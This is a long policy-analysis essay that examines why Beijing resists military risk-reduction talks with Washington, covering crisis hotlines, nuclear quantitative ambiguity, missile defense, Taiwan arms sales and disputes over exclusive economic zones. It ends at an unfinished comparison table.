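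Close calls did not obviously change that judgment. In September 2018, a Chinese warship steamed at an American destroyer near Gaven Reef in the South China Sea and came within 41 meters. Yet the number of freedom of navigation operations the press reported in that sea rose from one in 2015 to ten in 2020, then fell to five in 2021. American reconnaissance flights there have been steadier. SCSPI, the Beijing research group, counted about 1,200 in 2021 and about as many in 2025, although China suspended several military channels for part of the time between.

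These totals do not rule out a smaller effect. Fear of a collision may lead a commander to keep a plane farther from the coast or choose a less provocative route, and public records do not show patrols that were never ordered. But Beijing says it wants American forces to leave, and there is little sign that danger is making them do so.

Refusing to talk may have given Beijing a different kind of leverage. In 2023 China refused a meeting between the two countries' defense chiefs unless Washington lifted its sanctions on Li Shangfu, the Chinese minister. Biden said his administration was considering this, but the State Department then walked the remark back, according to *Why China Won't Talk with America's Military* (2023) by Yun Sun, who directs the China program at the Stimson Center. Sun argues that Beijing wants the Americans to worry, ask for reassurance and not get it. The episode gives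 her argument some support, though the possible concession was lifting sanctions, not reducing patrols, and China never received it.

### Crises as chances to gain ground

Beijing might also expect to gain from a crisis itself. In the seat-belt argument, by contrast, fear restrains the United States, and Beijing benefits most if no collision ever happens. A government that hopes to gain from a crisis has to believe it can control one after it starts.

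David Santoro, who heads the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, thinks Chinese leaders do hold this view. He wrote the opening chapter of a collection on China's military decision-making edited by Kamphausen (2023). In the abridged version published by Asia Times, he argues that Beijing's first aim in a crisis is to "win" and that reducing the risk of escalation comes second at best. He ties this to a belief that military crises and even wars, except nuclear war, can be kept under control. If he is right, Beijing would also distrust a hotline because it would expect Washington to use the line to prevail.

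Some of this view appears in PLA writing. The Crisis Group quotes a passage from the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* which says that a crisis brings opportunities as well as risks. The two sides can show their bottom lines, learn what leverage the other has and "finally reach a compromise". This describes hard bargaining and is less alarming than the word "win" suggests. The Crisis Group adds that American officials also sometimes see crises as chances to advance their own agenda.

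An unofficial exercise described by the Crisis Group shows how such bargaining could become dangerous. Retired officials and scholars from both countries imagined that a collision had left an American warship aground in the Paracel Islands, in waters that China claims. In the scenario, China might deny the Americans access to the ship, while Washington, which does not recognize the claim, would feel bound to send help. Both teams sent ships and aircraft to the same place with opposite orders before they found a compromise.

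Sun writes that some Chinese policymakers go further and think a military crisis could help establish ground rules for American forces near China. She reports that more and more strategists believe the two countries need something like the Cuban missile crisis before they can negotiate how to coexist. People who hold this view expect such a crisis to produce rules that suit China better than the ones Washington now offers.

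The one real collision offers little encouragement to those who hold this view, because American reconnaissance flights continued after it. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. China held the crew for 11 days and demanded an apology. Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorized landing, but it did not accept blame for the collision.

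### American testimony and Chinese authors

Much of the evidence that China sees danger as a way to restrain the United States comes from what Americans say they heard, and their accounts are less independent than their number suggests. Campbell, Kahl and Doshi all served in the Biden administration, and the people Chivvis and Hsia interviewed were also former officials of that administration. Colleagues who read the same reports and discussed the same refusals could easily have settled on the same explanation. That explanation also suited them, because it implied that the patrols worried Beijing and that Washington was not to blame for the failure of the talks.

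Chivvis and Hsia warn that their interviewees may have inflated their own roles and that a definitive account of Beijing's view will have to wait for Chinese records. It is also possible that Chinese negotiators talked about emboldening the United States partly to win more concessions in return for an agreement. But Campbell made his seat-belt remark seven years before Biden took office, and Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Washington Examiner that Kahl's assessment matched what he was hearing directly from the Chinese government.

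Chinese authors who state this view under their own names are hard to find. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, comes close in an essay that Santoro quotes, where he complains that Americans want China to guarantee their "so-called 'security'" while they challenge China. His complaint resembles the comparison of safety measures to a speeder's seat belt, but he objects that the request is unfair and does not argue that the danger is useful. The Crisis Group cites both Zhou and Zhang Tuosheng among the Chinese and American experts who want better crisis management. Zhang's 2021 article calls strengthening crisis management the most urgent task in China's security relations with the United States and Japan.

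The Crisis Group's anonymous interviewees, most of whom had worked for government or military think tanks, are more direct. One said in September 2021 that Beijing worried that very clear commitments would make American operators less restrained. This is the closest thing to a Chinese statement of the whole argument, but it comes from a single conversation. Campbell acknowledges that opinion in the PLA is divided. He writes that some officers have argued for more openness with American forces, but that Party leaders prefer ambiguity because they think it strengthens deterrence and leaves them more choices in a crisis.

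Chinese state media give another reason for the refusals. Global Times' *US talks about communication, but sincerity falls short*, written around the June 2023 Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defense conference in Singapore, blames American patrols and exercises near China and doubts that Washington wants to talk. In *Little hope of progress on US-China military talks*, a commentator for Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, citing Sun, allows that Beijing's position might be part of a strategy but puts more weight on mistrust. Public silence about danger being useful is weak evidence against the theory, because a government that hoped to keep the Americans uncertain would be unlikely to say so publicly.

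The timing of the refusals is a bigger problem for this view. Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, has called canceling meetings a highly expressive policy tool that requires little sacrifice. Chivvis and Hsia quote Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador in Beijing, as saying that China grants or withdraws access as reward or punishment. If Beijing mainly valued the danger, it would have reason to keep channels closed even when relations were good.

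The Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 is also hard to explain this way. Working-level Chinese officials urged Washington not to shoot it down, yet China's military leaders declined repeated requests for a call from Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. There was no American patrol to discourage, and Beijing badly wanted American restraint, so it had good reason to take the call. Chivvis and Hsia interpret the refusals as a sign that military leaders were unable to discuss a politically sensitive matter. They also mention a theory that Chinese officers avoid talks because they would look ineffective at home if the Americans ignored them. American officials cannot tell from an unanswered call whether a Chinese officer lacks permission to talk or is trying to frighten them.

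### When the danger seems real

In the autumn of 2020, rumors spread in Beijing that Donald Trump would start a limited war to win re-election. The Crisis Group describes fears of an attack on Chinese outposts in the Spratly Islands, while Santoro and Sun describe fears of a crisis around Taiwan. The PLA raised its readiness, and a former Pentagon official recalled that by mid-October Chinese anxieties "had gone off the rails".

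This time Chinese officials looked for reassurance. Milley told his Chinese counterpart in a call that no attack was coming. War on the Rocks lists the call among the few successes of the defense telephone link. At the end of October, a Chinese defense spokesman publicly denied that Washington intended to create a military crisis.

The weaker side may need such a channel more than the stronger one. If it misreads an exercise as an attack, it has fewer forces to spare and more to lose by waiting. Santoro cites research finding that China has usually de-escalated once it saw an acute risk of confrontation with the United States. Sun reconciles this with the refusals of 2023 by arguing that Beijing thought war was unlikely then because Washington was preoccupied with Ukraine. On her account, Beijing finds danger useful only while it feels fairly safe. That makes the theory more plausible but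 also harder to test, since it can explain almost any Chinese decision to talk or not by how safe Beijing felt at the time.

Beijing also cannot confine the danger to American forces, and the man who died in the 2001 collision was a Chinese pilot. Pilots and captains make the decisive choices within seconds, and as a Chinese analyst told the Crisis Group, "Humans have emotions and lose control". Pressure meant to drive American forces away can also bring the United States more partners. The Washington Examiner linked China's ambition to push the United States out of the region with its neighbors' search for closer defense ties with Washington.

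In a simulation described by the Crisis Group, the PLA had accidentally shot down an American reconnaissance plane during a live-fire drill. The organizers told only the Chinese team that it was an accident. When the Chinese gave few details in their first call, the Americans thought the Chinese were hiding something and began to wonder whether the PLA had fired on purpose. The Chinese players had assumed that the Americans already knew what had happened, and were not trying to create uncertainty.

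## The view that limits and openness hold back the weaker side

Chinese nuclear specialists say that a country with few nuclear weapons is safer if its opponent does not know how many it has or where they are. They give this as a reason for Chinese officers to say little in a crisis, though Americans may suspect a tactic. American proposals for reducing risk, however, often begin with sharing more information with the other side.

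Wu Riqiang, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University, has worked this argument out in the most detail. In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), an essay for the website Lawfare, Wu writes that Washington and Moscow designed their Cold War risk-reduction measures to calm each side's fear of a surprise attack, while China came to arms control as a much weaker nuclear power with different worries. In the journal article behind the essay, *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025), he describes a Chinese arms control tradition that protects military modernization, puts new capabilities ahead of reassurance and risk reduction, and keeps a high level of secrecy.

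On Wu's account, Chinese leaders could dislike the danger and still think that the usual remedies disadvantage China more than the United States. Susan Thornton, a retired diplomat who ran the State Department's East Asia bureau until 2018, makes a similar comparison in a commentary for the Stimson Center. The United States and the Soviet Union had about equal arsenals, and their forces met all over the world, so both sides gave up roughly as much by being open. Neither condition holds between the United States and China. Thornton also thinks Beijing expects uncertainty to keep Washington cautious, so secrecy may both protect China's forces and restrain American ones.

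### Nuclear threats and test bans

Wu traces the tradition to the 1950s. Chinese leaders decided to build a nuclear bomb in January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. They faced more threats in the two Taiwan Strait crises of that decade. When China tested its first device in October 1964, the government said it was responding to American "nuclear blackmail". The 2025 white paper still explains the decision that way. In a commentary for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), Clarke sees the tradition's influence in the white paper.

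A second lesson came from the border crisis of 1969, when the Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear weapons. China had had the bomb for five years, but its leaders had little confidence in it, as Wu (2013) shows in *Certainty of Uncertainty*. Their nuclear force was two bombers and a small number of medium-range missiles, which an attacker could easily have destroyed on the ground. Premier Zhou Enlai told his Soviet counterpart that China would resist an attack "to the end", but he did not mention nuclear retaliation. American officials had an equally low opinion of the force. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, said that the United States could not disarm the Soviet Union but had some ability to disarm China.

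The test bans gave Beijing a reason to distrust arms control. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. They tried without success to bring in China, which had not yet tested a nuclear weapon. Beijing called the treaty a "big fraud", according to *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* (Rust, 2025). Guo Xiaobing, a Chinese arms control specialist, writes in the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* that China long regarded the treaty as a tool for preserving the American and Soviet nuclear monopoly. China proposed instead that all countries destroy all their nuclear weapons.

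In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion. By Wu's count, the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45. Tests show whether a warhead is reliable and whether a new design works, so in his view the treaty locked China's program at a low technical level. China signed anyway, which suggests that the tradition does not rule out every unequal limit. China's State Council Information Office presents the small number of tests as restraint meant to avoid provoking an arms race. That account fits poorly with Wu's complaint, because it implies that China chose the disadvantage he attributes to the treaty.

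The ban is now in dispute. In October 2025 President Trump ordered American testing to resume, and in February 2026 a senior State Department official accused China of a secret test in June 2020. China called the accusation groundless. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the treaty's monitoring organization detected two small seismic events near China's test site on the day of the alleged test but could not determine their cause. By Wu's reasoning, China would have more to learn than the United States from a return to testing.

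### How secrecy protects a small force

China first had long-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s, and for years it had very few. Li Bin of Tsinghua University explains in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* that such a small force was unlikely to survive a first strike. China therefore relied on quantitative ambiguity, keeping the number of its weapons secret so that an attacker could not be sure of destroying them all.

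An example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose the United States knows the location of 20 Chinese missiles and has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Now suppose American planners also estimate a 30 percent chance that China has hidden missiles they cannot target. The attack can destroy every missile only if there are no hidden ones, so the chance of complete success falls to 0.36 × 0.70, or about 25 percent.

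The hidden missiles do not have to be real, as long as American planners think they might be. Even an honest declaration would therefore make China less safe. If China announced that it had exactly 20 missiles, and the Americans believed it, their chance of a perfect strike would go back up to 36 percent.

In his 2013 article, Wu calls an attacker's doubt about whether a first strike would succeed "first strike uncertainty" and considers how much of it is enough to deter an attack. He cites McGeorge Bundy, a former American national security adviser, who thought an attacker would need to destroy very nearly 100 percent of the other side's weapons to feel safe. By that standard, a 25 percent chance of destroying them all should be too low for almost any attacker.

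History also suggests that the threshold for deterrence is low. In the mid-1970s China had about 25 liquid-fueled DF-3 missiles, which took about four hours to prepare for launch. American intelligence nevertheless concluded in 1974 that China had a "modest but credible" ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders did not share that confidence until the mid-1980s, because their missile units at first could not launch without help from outside technicians. Foreign analysts could not see this weakness and assumed that the missiles worked. Wu concludes that China regards uncertainty as an advantage, while the United States regards it as a danger.

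### Better sensors and a larger arsenal

Li writes that American detection improved until secrecy about numbers no longer gave enough protection. Extending the same calculation to better sensors shows this problem, and then extending it to a larger force shows one possible answer.

| Chinese force and American capabilities | Chance that a first strike destroys every missile |
|---|---|
| 20 known missiles, 95% chance of destroying each | 36% |
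| The same, plus a 30% chance of hidden missiles | 25% |
| 20 known missiles, 99% chance of destroying each, 5% chance of hidden missiles | 78% |
| 100 known missiles, 99% chance of destroying each, 5% chance of hidden missiles | 35% |

Better sensors and more accurate weapons raise the attacker's chance of complete success from one in four to more than three in four. China can reverse most of that increase by building five times as many missiles.

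The weaker side can also make each missile harder to hit. China put missiles on trucks and submarines for this purpose, but neither was a complete solution. In 2013 Wu described DF-21 launchers that needed six service vehicles and could fire only from sites that crews had already surveyed. The missiles spent most of peacetime in garrisons, where an attacker might find them, and China's submarines were noisy. The United States has since strengthened its tracking of Chinese submarines and, according to Li, is trying to follow mobile missiles from space. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu modeled an American first strike with the forces of 2000 and 2010 and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured".

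China has since built a much larger force. Wu puts the arsenal at around 260 warheads in 2015, and Kristensen and colleagues estimated about 620 in July 2026. The Pentagon reported slower growth in 2024 but still expects more than 1,000 by 2030, though it has dropped an earlier projection of about 1,500 by 2035. Even that would have been less than half the current American stockpile. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, and Kristensen (2026) estimates only about 34 may have been on missiles in January.

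The most visible part of the buildup is three desert fields with 320 silos for intercontinental missiles. Anyone with satellite pictures can count the silos, but it is much harder to tell which ones are full. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100, while Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial images and found no sign of widespread loading. An attacker who could not tell which were full would have to aim at all 320, so the fields may give China a new form of the concealment it has long depended on.

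China is also building early-warning satellites and radars. The Pentagon believes China intends to be able to launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Kristensen and colleagues are less certain, and point out that the United States and Russia have long had this ability and call it stabilizing. The ability would make China's silos less vulnerable, but it would also make a false alarm far more dangerous.

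### Missile defense and Golden Dome

American strategists use the term "damage limitation" for efforts to reduce the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do, by destroying them before launch or shooting them down in flight. Each method makes the other more effective. In the example of 20 known missiles, each has a 5 percent chance of surviving the first strike. If interceptors then stop four out of five survivors, the chance that any given missile reaches the United States falls to 1 percent, and the chance that none of the 20 gets through rises from 36 to 82 percent. If China had 400 missiles, the chance of stopping them all the same way would be less than 2 percent.

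Chinese experts have objected to American missile defense since the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1980s plan to put weapons in space. Washington used to answer that its homeland defenses were not directed at China. Li thinks this was never a substantial explanation, and the Trump administration has now dropped it. Its planned Golden Dome system would use interceptors on land, at sea and in space. Guo, whom Li cites, says it is the first strategic missile defense that the United States has publicly aimed at peer or near-peer competitors. Li writes that, from a Chinese perspective, Washington has publicly abandoned strategic stability.

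Peach reports that Chinese participants at the July 2025 Track 2 meeting also worried that interceptors in orbit could attack satellites. The Americans conceded that Golden Dome might be destabilizing, but said it would be expensive and was unlikely to be working before Trump left office. This gives Chinese planners limited reassurance, because their missiles and submarines will still have to face whatever later presidents build.

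### Mutual vulnerability

Chinese experts therefore want Washington to accept mutual vulnerability, in which each side can retaliate whatever the other does first. In a 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, writes that many of them think it reduces the risk of an arms race and of either side using nuclear weapons in a crisis. Wu says Chinese strategists are unlikely to see avoiding nuclear risk as a shared interest until they believe their forces can survive a first strike. He wants Washington to accept vulnerability and show restraint in offensive and defensive weapons. He also wants China to rethink its tradition, partly through dialogue.

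Americans disagree about whether Washington should acknowledge that it is vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. Li describes one camp that considers China's ability to retaliate "a fact of life" and another that thinks the United States cannot accept being vulnerable. Rust, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, belongs to the first camp and argues that Washington would only be acknowledging what is already true.

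But a statement that changed nothing would be of little use to China either. A statement would help Beijing only by making it harder for Washington to justify Golden Dome or plans to target the new silos, and it might not do that. Li mentions a Chinese view that the Americans who attend nuclear dialogues often favor strategic stability but cannot stop their government from building weapons that undermine it.

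An American acceptance of vulnerability could also worry US allies. Wu's 2013 article quotes Denis Healey, a former British defense secretary, who said it took only a 5 percent chance of American retaliation to deter the Russians but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. Japan, which depends on American nuclear protection, might take such an acceptance as a sign that the United States would not risk its own cities to defend it.

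### Worst-case planning

Wu (2013) observed in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* that Chinese scholars generally stress the stability that comes from forces able to survive an attack, while most Western scholars worry that new Chinese weapons will make a crisis more likely to escalate. One American objection is that a country which hides its arsenal while rapidly enlarging it invites others to plan for the worst. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of US nuclear forces, as saying that China had outpaced every previous American estimate. Senator Tom Cotton concluded that it was fair to assume China would move even faster in future.

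The general's claim holds for some recent estimates but not for older ones. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 1984 projection by the Defense Intelligence Agency of more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and a 1999 projection of more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's actual figure for 2020 was in the low 200s. American analysts have been wrong in both directions. But underestimating is usually worse for a military planner than overestimating, so secrecy still pushes American plans upward.

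Wu acknowledges part of this problem in his chapter of the Carnegie Endowment collection, writing that secrecy has led some foreign scholars to greatly overestimate the number of China's weapons and therefore to oppose cuts in their own countries' arsenals. This problem is inherent in quantitative ambiguity, which protects China by encouraging opponents to think it may have more weapons than it does. Beijing should expect the Pentagon to allow for hidden missiles when it decides how many weapons to buy, as well as when it considers an attack.

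Most Chinese scholars reply that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers. The white paper takes the same position and presents the no-first-use pledge as China's most practical form of transparency. Supporters point out that Washington worries about North Korea's few weapons but not about Britain's larger arsenal. Western scholars answer that a government can change its intentions, or lie about them, much faster than it can build missiles. Chinese writers also doubt that openness would bring any reward. Chen Zhou, whom Wu cites, expects Western countries to keep finding pretexts to criticize China even if it disclosed more.

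Chinese writers disagree about secrecy. Yang Chengjun, whom Wu also cites, thinks that too much of it shows a lack of confidence and that China could safely be more open. The government's own statements weaken its case. Officials call the Pentagon's figures exaggerated, but Kristensen and colleagues note that they have barely acknowledged the three silo fields visible in satellite images.

### The fear of a freer hand around Taiwan

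Another American objection is that if neither side can use nuclear weapons without suffering retaliation, each may feel freer to fight with conventional weapons. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. A China no longer afraid of American nuclear weapons, for example, might be more willing to attack Taiwan. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), a paper from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, finds that a stronger nuclear force gives China more options in a conflict over Taiwan, but that China still appears to follow its no-first-use policy.

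Li sees a contradiction in Washington using the paradox as a reason to reject mutual vulnerability and building defenses against Chinese missiles, while asking China to talk about strategic stability. In his view, China therefore needs a more credible deterrent. The white paper states that China has never used nuclear weapons to threaten anyone.

Neither reply quite meets the objection. The American worry is mainly that the two arsenals would cancel each other out, leaving Taiwan's defense to conventional forces that have to cross an ocean, rather than that China would threaten to use nuclear weapons. A stronger Chinese answer would be that the United States cannot remove its vulnerability by refusing to accept it. If the United States cannot reliably disarm China, any extra freedom China gains around Taiwan exists whether Washington admits it or not. Kristensen and colleagues also mention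 that leaders who trust their weapons to survive may be less likely to overreact in a crisis.

Tong Zhao's work gives the American worry more support. In his account, summarized in Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* (2026), the buildup came largely from a belief that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and its broader aim was to undermine "US confidence in its overall dominance". A force built for that purpose would need to impress Washington as well as survive an attack, and it is hard to say when it would be large enough. Zhao also notes that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy. Wu and Li may therefore be explaining how specialists think, and Xi may have ordered the silos for other reasons.

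### Openness as the arsenal grows

The argument from weakness explains why China refuses to disclose how many warheads it has much better than it explains why China avoids a hotline. A call between two commanders reveals nothing about where missiles are, and neither does a rule about how close two aircraft may fly. Launch notices reveal a little more, but according to the white paper, China has an agreement to exchange them with Russia, whose arsenal is also far larger than China's. The obstacle to a similar agreement with Washington must therefore be at least partly the relationship between the two countries.

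China has also been open even when it was weaker. Li recalls that in the early 1990s it showed American nuclear scientists around its weapons laboratory and test site. The United States had indicated that it would receive Chinese scientists at its Nevada site in return, but then refused, and Li says Chinese organizers have worried about reciprocity ever since. The episode suggests that American behavior can affect China's openness as much as the size of China's arsenal does.

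If weakness is nevertheless the main cause of the secrecy, China should become more open as its forces grow. Rust thinks this may happen soon. *大国竞争中的军备控制与全球战略稳定*, a Chinese study of American and Soviet arms talks, likewise accepts the gap in arsenals as a reason to refuse three-way reductions with Washington and Moscow. But it expects that China will find it hard to avoid some form of arms control in the near future. China's suspicion that limits are meant to hold it back also affects how it sees proposals to restrict military AI.

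There is little sign of the change so far. China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2015, but it has not reported its stock of separated plutonium, a material for warheads, to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017. Chinese experts can answer that American sensors and defenses have also improved, so China may feel no safer with 620 warheads than it did with 260. Outside pressure for openness may also be weakening. In Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026), Tong Zhao writes that Beijing has tended to respond more to collective international pressure than to American demands alone. With all five permanent members of the UN Security Council now building up their nuclear programs, he sees much less risk of a backlash against China.

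## The view that sovereignty and US conduct must come first

When Chinese officials explain in public why military talks with the United States stall, they say that Washington creates the danger by selling arms to Taiwan, flying reconnaissance missions near China's coast and patrolling waters that China claims. They seldom mention China's weakness. They want the United States to stop these activities, and they object to rules that would only make them safer.

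This view starts from what Beijing calls its core interests, matters on which it says it will not compromise, above all sovereignty, Taiwan and Communist Party rule. Diplomats use the term "linkage" when Beijing makes talks on one subject depend on how Washington behaves on another.

### How American power becomes a sovereignty question

American military strength in the western Pacific would worry any Chinese government. Beijing also treats it as a question of sovereignty, because possible American intervention is one of the main obstacles to taking Taiwan by force. Beijing therefore sees the American presence as interference in a domestic matter, and a flight that locates Chinese radars looks like preparation for further interference.

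After Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that Taiwan and the mainland belong to one China and called this "the real status quo of the Taiwan Strait". *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, an edition of the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, includes his remarks in its collection of Chinese statements on the summit. By Wang's definition, American arms sales disturb the status quo, though Washington thinks they preserve it. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, went further, saying that keeping the peace does not mean keeping Taiwan and the mainland divided.

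The arms dispute goes back to promises made when Washington switched recognition from Taipei to Beijing. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 directs the US government to make enough arms available for Taiwan to defend itself. In a 1982 joint communiqué with China, Washington said it intended to reduce these sales gradually and did not seek to continue them in the long term. Chinese officials treat later sales as a breach of that promise. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used this argument to justify countermeasures against six American military companies and five executives.

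President Ronald Reagan wrote in a memo accompanying the promise that any reduction in arms sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution, according to AsiaOne's *Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* (2026). He also gave Taiwan the Six Assurances, which included that Washington had set no date for ending the sales and had not agreed to consult Beijing about them.

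China signed neither the memo nor the assurances, so it can reasonably say that they do not bind it. But the communiqué itself records China's policy of striving for a peaceful solution just before the American promise, which supports Reagan's reading. American officials can add that the PLA now operates around Taiwan almost every day. Beijing answers that it needs to because Taiwan's leaders, encouraged by American weapons, are moving toward independence.

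### The law on military activity off the coast

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state sovereignty over a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles. The exclusive economic zone (EEZ) lies beyond the territorial sea and can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. The state controls fishing, oil and other resources there, but foreign ships and aircraft keep their freedom of navigation and overflight. The treaty does not expressly permit or forbid military reconnaissance in the zone. The 2001 collision near Hainan happened in China's EEZ.

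China bases its argument on more general provisions of the treaty. Foreign states must have "due regard" for the coastal state's rights in its EEZ and use the sea for peaceful purposes, and China does not regard collecting intelligence for a possible war against it as peaceful. The treaty also requires the coastal state's consent for marine scientific research. Chinese lawyers say this requirement applies to American naval ships that map the seabed or measure how sound travels through water, which helps in hunting submarines.

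The United States answers that an EEZ gives a country economic rights but no general right to exclude foreign forces. The treaty bars ships from gathering intelligence while passing through another country's territorial sea, but it has no such ban for the EEZ. Washington also treats military surveys as separate from scientific research. Most countries accept the American view, though a minority, including Brazil, India and Malaysia, also claim some power to restrict foreign military activity in the zone.

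A second dispute concerns the territorial sea. China requires foreign warships to get permission before entering it. Washington says the treaty lets them pass through without permission if they do nothing threatening, and it conducts some of its freedom of navigation operations to assert that right.

The United States has never joined the convention, although it accepts the rules on navigation as customary law that binds every country. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 12, 2024*, the ministry accused the United States of hypocrisy for lecturing others about a treaty it refuses to join. The charge is embarrassing for Washington, but a country can interpret a treaty correctly without joining it. China is open to a similar charge, because it belongs to the convention but rejects a 2016 ruling under it that went against China's claims in the South China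 Sea.

China's own navy increasingly benefits from the American interpretation. Chinese warships have sailed through the American EEZ off Alaska, where US forces watch them but do not dispute their right to be there. If China's interpretation applied everywhere, other countries could object to Chinese patrols on the same grounds.

The two sides could agree on safety rules without settling their legal dispute. Diplomats often include a clause stating that a rule does not affect either side's legal position. A Chinese pilot could then keep a safe distance from an American plane without China conceding that the plane had a right to be there. But Beijing's deeper objection is to the flight itself, and such a clause would not address that.

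### The suspension of July 2024

The clearest official example of linkage concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2023, China and the United States held consultations in Washington on arms control and nonproliferation. By the following summer, American officials were complaining that China had declined another round and had given no substantive answer to their proposals.

*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, the ministry's transcript, records China's response. Lin said that continued arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations, so China had decided to hold off on discussing a new round. He held the United States wholly responsible. He said China was still willing to communicate, but the United States first had to respect China's core interests and "create necessary conditions for dialogue and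 exchange".

State Department spokesman Matthew Miller replied the same day that the decision "undermines strategic stability" and makes an arms race more likely. He said that Washington remained open to concrete measures to reduce risk. Liang's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024) reports his reply and lists four American approvals of equipment for Taiwan between December 2023 and June 2024. The approvals totaled just over $1 billion and covered aircraft parts, drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving on a target. Congress had also provided $2 billion for military financing in April.

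Lin's statement is better evidence of linkage than the American recollections behind the seat-belt theory, because in it a Chinese official named the American action, the talks it affected and the condition for resuming them. It is weaker evidence that arms sales were the real cause, because the Americans had been complaining about China's silence for weeks before Lin gave this reason. China had also attended the November 2023 consultations even though the Biden administration had told Congress that August that it would offer Taiwan military financing for the first time. Beijing may have found the first round unhelpful and later used the arms sales to explain its absence, or the growing number of sales may have changed its mind.

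### Two Chinese schools of strategic stability

Miller said the suspension harmed strategic stability, but many Chinese officials would have said the arms sales had already harmed it. Li Bin, the Tsinghua nuclear specialist, explains this disagreement in his Brookings essay by dividing Chinese experts into two schools.

Scholars in the holistic school, which Li associates with Men Honghua of Tongji University, see strategic stability as the stability of the whole relationship between countries, in which nuclear weapons are one factor among many. Li says this view is widely influential among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners. He thinks it may explain why nuclear dialogues with Chinese experts often have general political topics on the agenda.

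Li and the military scholar Lu Yin belong to what Li calls the reductionist school, which uses the narrow definition, based on incentives to strike first or engage in an arms race. Its members often attend nuclear dialogues but have less academic influence. American nuclear experts may therefore spend much of their time with Chinese colleagues who share their definition, while the diplomats who decide whether official talks take place are more likely to use the broad one.

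This may also reconcile two American findings that seem to conflict. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), from the research organization CNA, found that Chinese writings usually define strategic stability narrowly. Tong Zhao's study for the Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese political leaders use the term for the whole relationship with the United States. To them, a stable relationship requires above all that Washington accept the legitimacy of China's political system, coexist peacefully with China and respect its core interests. Zhao thought the term so confusing that he used "political stability" and "nuclear stability" instead.

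Under the holistic view, Taiwan and nuclear weapons are both part of strategic stability, so Taiwan was relevant to the nuclear talks in 2024. China's suspension of the talks is harder to defend under the narrow view, because if the talks are meant to make a nuclear attack less likely, an arms sale that raises tension is a reason to hold them sooner.

The narrow school also objects to American conduct. Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, took part in a Track 2 meeting in Shanghai in March 2024. In Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, he recalls a well-known American scholar saying that the United States could accept Chinese retaliation with a few warheads but not with dozens or hundreds. Liu Chong concluded that Americans equate stability with the present balance of power. He asks whether Americans, if they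 cannot accept a China that can certainly retaliate, mean to use nuclear weapons to coerce it in a crisis.

Li adds that Washington has let politics interrupt nuclear talks too. After George W. Bush took office in 2001, his government asked the organizers of an annual US-China arms control conference to take strategic stability off the agenda. In 2018 Washington imposed sanctions, including visa bans, on the PLA's Equipment Development Department for buying Russian weapons. The department was an important source of experts for the dialogues. These sanctions were much like the Chinese practice that American officials criticize, since a dispute over Russian arms made nuclear talks harder. But Li does not suggest that Washington meant the sanctions to stop the dialogue, whereas Beijing stopped the consultations deliberately.

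### "Constructive strategic stability"

At their Beijing summit on May 14 and 15, 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The phrase came from the Chinese side, and the Carnegie Endowment called Trump's acceptance of it unexpected. Both governments used it in their accounts of the summit, but only Beijing explained its meaning at length.

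Wang Yi divided the phrase into four kinds of stability. In "positive" stability, cooperation is the mainstay of the relationship, and in "healthy" stability, competition stays within proper limits. "Constant" stability means that the two governments can manage their differences, and "lasting" stability means that they can expect peace. Wang then said that, as a bottom line, both sides must abide by their three joint communiqués and respect each other's core interests, political systems and right to development.

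The American account, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), is mostly about trade.

| Subject | Wang Yi's account | White House fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
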